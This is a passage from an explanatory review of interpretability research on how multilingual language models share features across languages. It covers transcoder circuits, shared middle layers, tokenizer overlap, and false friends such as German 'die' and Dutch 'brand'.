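This is good evidence that the models reuse part of their grammatical processing across languages. It doesn't show that the rest is shared, since different neurons in each language could write to the same "plural" direction. Separate detectors for German and Afrikaans "die" would be a good example, except that Afrikaans "die" carries no information about the noun's number, so only the German detector would be expected to write to that direction.

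### Separate detectors in a shared circuit

Researchers have used cross-layer transcoders to see how early detectors connect to shared features. A cross-layer transcoder is a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers from a small number of active features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed output of that layer and all later ones, which makes it easier to trace how features affect one another.

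Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, revisit an earlier 2025 Anthropic study that applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The researchers gave the model three prompts asking for the opposite of "small", one each in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to be the answer.

The computation had three parts: the operation (find the opposite), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer. The three languages largely shared the features for the first two parts, which determined the answer's meaning. Early features helped select its language by responding to cues such as an opening quotation mark in a French text or the beginning of a Chinese document. A feature for a quotation mark in French is a token-in-context feature, much like the "die" neurons.

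Interventions supported each part of this account. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language for every prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but not the question being answered.

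The account is incomplete. The first of these interventions needed six times the normal activation, which suggests that the traced features are only part of the mechanism. The method also doesn't capture how features change where attention heads attend, which the researchers think matters here. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuit for all three.

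A broader test used paragraphs on many subjects and their translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the earliest and latest layers. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese.

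### Whether sharing depends on English

Most large models are trained mainly on English, so a "shared" representation might be an English one. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 20% to 90%. They trained another model on equal amounts of only the other four languages. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, which matters because a dictionary trained mostly on English, like the one Brinkmann and colleagues used, may have too little capacity for features found only in other languages.

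They scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across languages, the same idea as LAPE, and gave frequently active features more weight. The average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. This held for every training mixture. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B also showed the pattern, but a set of models with only four layers did not.

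The shared middle layers don't require English, but English can still have a special role in them when it dominates the training data. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations, which relied more on language-specific features. Harrasse and colleagues found that a model's dominant language had fewer features that were active through most of the text in that language. They suggest that English acts as a default output that needs less explicit marking, which would also help explain why LAPE found so few English neurons in LLaMA-2.

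The low scores in the early layers are weaker evidence of separate processing than they look. Harrasse and colleagues report that early language-specific features often respond to a single token. A feature for " Haus" is active almost only in German because the word is German, and it would get a low score even if the model immediately mapped the word to the same meaning as " house". In some of the circuits they traced, words with the same meaning were already linked in the first layer if the tokenizer had left them whole. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble.

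### How the language reaches the output

If languages share features in the middle layers, the model still needs information about which language to write, and the residual stream can carry that information forward. Harrasse and colleagues found features in the last layers that were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language. They traced these features' activations back to early features and the token embeddings, as approximately weighted sums.

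The model can therefore carry information about the language separately from the shared features. A "die in German" feature might be one of the early features that a late German feature draws on. If so, it would help the model both interpret "die" and continue in German. The researchers did not single out such a feature. They did find early features like Anthropic's quotation-mark ones, but not consistently across prompts, so the detectors in the "small" circuit may be less typical than that example suggests.

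When Harrasse and colleagues set one language's late features to zero and added another's, the right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking. To make it the top prediction, they usually had to change more features or try several strengths. The late features were mostly inactive at the beginning of a text, where French, English and German can be hard to tell apart. The toy neuron had the same difficulty with "In Berlin war die".

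### Evidence of separation

Researchers who compared circuits for the same task in two languages have mostly found overlap. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites two such comparisons from 2024. One, by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, found grammatical circuits shared by English and Spanish, according to Boguraev and colleagues.

Determiners, such as "the" and German "die", seem to be an exception. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, the circuits that predict determiners stayed largely language-specific. One likely reason is that the right article depends on facts specific to each language. The word for "moon" is masculine in German ("der Mond") and feminine in French ("la lune"), so knowing that the next noun will mean "moon" is not enough to choose the article. These circuits are for writing a determiner, though, which is a different problem from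 reading "die".

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, looked at individual neurons. They gave models the same input in ten languages and recorded which MLP neurons had a positive activation at the last token, where the model predicts its answer. Their main model was BLOOMZ-7B, from 2022. They sorted the neurons into four types:

| Type | Active on |
|---|---|
| all-shared | all ten translations |
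| partly shared | some of them, but more than one |
| specific | exactly one |
| non-activated | none |

The proportions depended on the task. Recalling facts involved more language-specific and partly shared neurons, while judging whether one sentence follows from another involved far more all-shared neurons. Almost no neuron kept the same type across all the examples of a task. Switching off the all-shared neurons lowered performance by up to 91.6%.

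The changing types are compatible with a fixed list of language-specific neurons. A neuron that has nothing to do with language and fires at random on a tenth of all inputs would fire on exactly one of ten translations with a probability of 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 39%. It would fire on none 35% of the time and on two or more 26% of the time. It would therefore often count as "specific", but the language would vary at random. LAPE would leave such a neuron out because, over a large body of text, it fires equally often in every language.

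Some of the all-shared neurons may do general processing that any input needs, so the group's large effect doesn't show that meaning is shared, either.

Wang and colleagues also found that German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers. This conflicts with the result that grammatical directions transfer better between similar languages. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Recalling a fact depends less on syntax than verb agreement does, and single neurons are noisier than trained directions. German was also not among the 46 natural languages that BLOOM's developers selected for its training data, so this model is poorly suited to studying how German relates to other languages.

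### What happens when languages share spellings

A designer could avoid the ambiguity by giving "die" separate German and English vocabulary entries, so the model would not need a detector. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested how this separation helps or hurts a model in *False Friends Are Not Foes*.

The researchers trained 24 small models, each on English and one other language, using four vocabularies for each of six language pairs. In the first vocabulary, the two languages shared every token that occurred in both. In the second, they shared none, because each common token had a separate ID, and so a separate embedding, in each language. For the other two, the researchers used an existing multilingual model to rank the common tokens by how similar their vectors were in the two languages, then shared only the more similar half or only the less similar half.

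The researchers then trained each model further on English natural language inference data and tested it in the other language on XNLI, where random guessing scores about 33%.

| Second language | All shared | Similar meanings shared | Different meanings shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
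| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, most models did little better than guessing in the second language. Sharing only the tokens with different meanings helped a great deal, and for Spanish and German it helped as much as sharing only those with similar meanings. However, the two middle columns differ in how much text was shared, because tokens with different meanings made up as much as 80% of the text and those with similar meanings only 10 to 20%. Sharing tokens with similar meanings therefore helped much more per token.

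Kallini and colleagues compared each token's average sixth-layer vector in English with its average in the other language. For Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, when only the tokens with different meanings shared an embedding, their vectors were more alike across languages than those of tokens with similar meanings. For Spanish and German, the two groups were about equally alike. The researchers suggest that context does more to counteract a misleading embedding when the languages are close.

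These results complicate Harrasse and colleagues' conclusion that shared middle layers are a property of the architecture. All their models used one vocabulary for all languages. The models with no common tokens had the same kind of architecture, yet they transferred almost nothing from English. Common tokens may be what first leads a model to represent two languages in the same space during training. Ambiguous words like "die" would then be a side effect of a vocabulary that is useful overall. The effect may not always be this large, since some earlier studies of bilingual BERT models found that token overlap made little difference. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* proposes that limited capacity could also lead models to share representations across languages, and small models trained briefly may not show how strong this effect becomes.

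### Following a false friend through the layers

Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues' *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) is the nearest thing to a layer-by-layer study of ambiguous words. They trained small models on text three-quarters Dutch and one-quarter English, and varied which words shared an embedding across the two languages. The false friends in the study included "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch.

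For each word, the researchers took up to 500 sentences per language, averaged the model's vectors at that word, and compared the Dutch average with the English one. In the last of the 12 layers, false friends with a shared embedding were still more alike across the languages than those with separate embeddings. Results from layer 5 were very similar. With either vocabulary, the text before the word clearly differed between the two languages, so the model had the information it needed to tell them apart.

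The two vectors for "brand" began as the same embedding, so they can remain somewhat alike in the last layer even if the model has added "fire" to one and "make of product" to the other. Their overall similarity therefore can't show whether the model has failed to fully separate the two meanings or the vectors still carry information about the shared spelling.

The group also measured how well the models predicted false friends in Dutch sentences, such as "De beelden van de brand" ("the images of the fire"). With a common embedding, the models predicted these words better than matched Dutch words that don't exist in English. Most of this advantage came from word frequency, including frequency in English. English training text can therefore make a Dutch word more predictable even though the word means something else in English. This experiment measured the prediction of "brand" before the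 model reads it, but a test of a detector would have to look at the predictions that follow the word.

*Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested whether five publicly available models could tell apart the meanings of words spelled the same in two languages, such as "gift", which means "poison" in German. The models often scored below chance on these words, apparently because they treated identical spellings as having the same meaning. The models predate 2025, and part of the test presented words in isolation, which gives a detector no context to use. The result mainly suggests that a model can contain the right detectors and still answer explicit questions about a word's meaning badly.

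No published study appears to trace one ambiguous token from an early detector to a meaning shared between languages. The Claude study comes closest, but "small", "petit" and "小" are not ambiguous between the three languages, so the model could recognize each word without using context to identify its language.

"Brand" would be a better candidate than "die" because it has a clear meaning in each language. One could first find middle-layer features that are active on "fire" in English, "Feuer" in German and "feu" in French, then check at which layer they become active on Dutch "brand", using neutral sentences like the one about images so that other words don't suggest a fire. One would then turn off any early neurons or features that respond to "brand" only in Dutch. If the "fire" features faded and features for companies and products appeared, the detector would be helping to produce the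 shared meaning. If nothing changed, the model must be reaching that meaning another way, perhaps through attention or many weaker detectors. For German "die", one would look for a shared grammatical feature such as "plural" instead, using sentences where only the article reveals the number, as in "die Fenster" ("the windows") and "das Fenster" ("the window").
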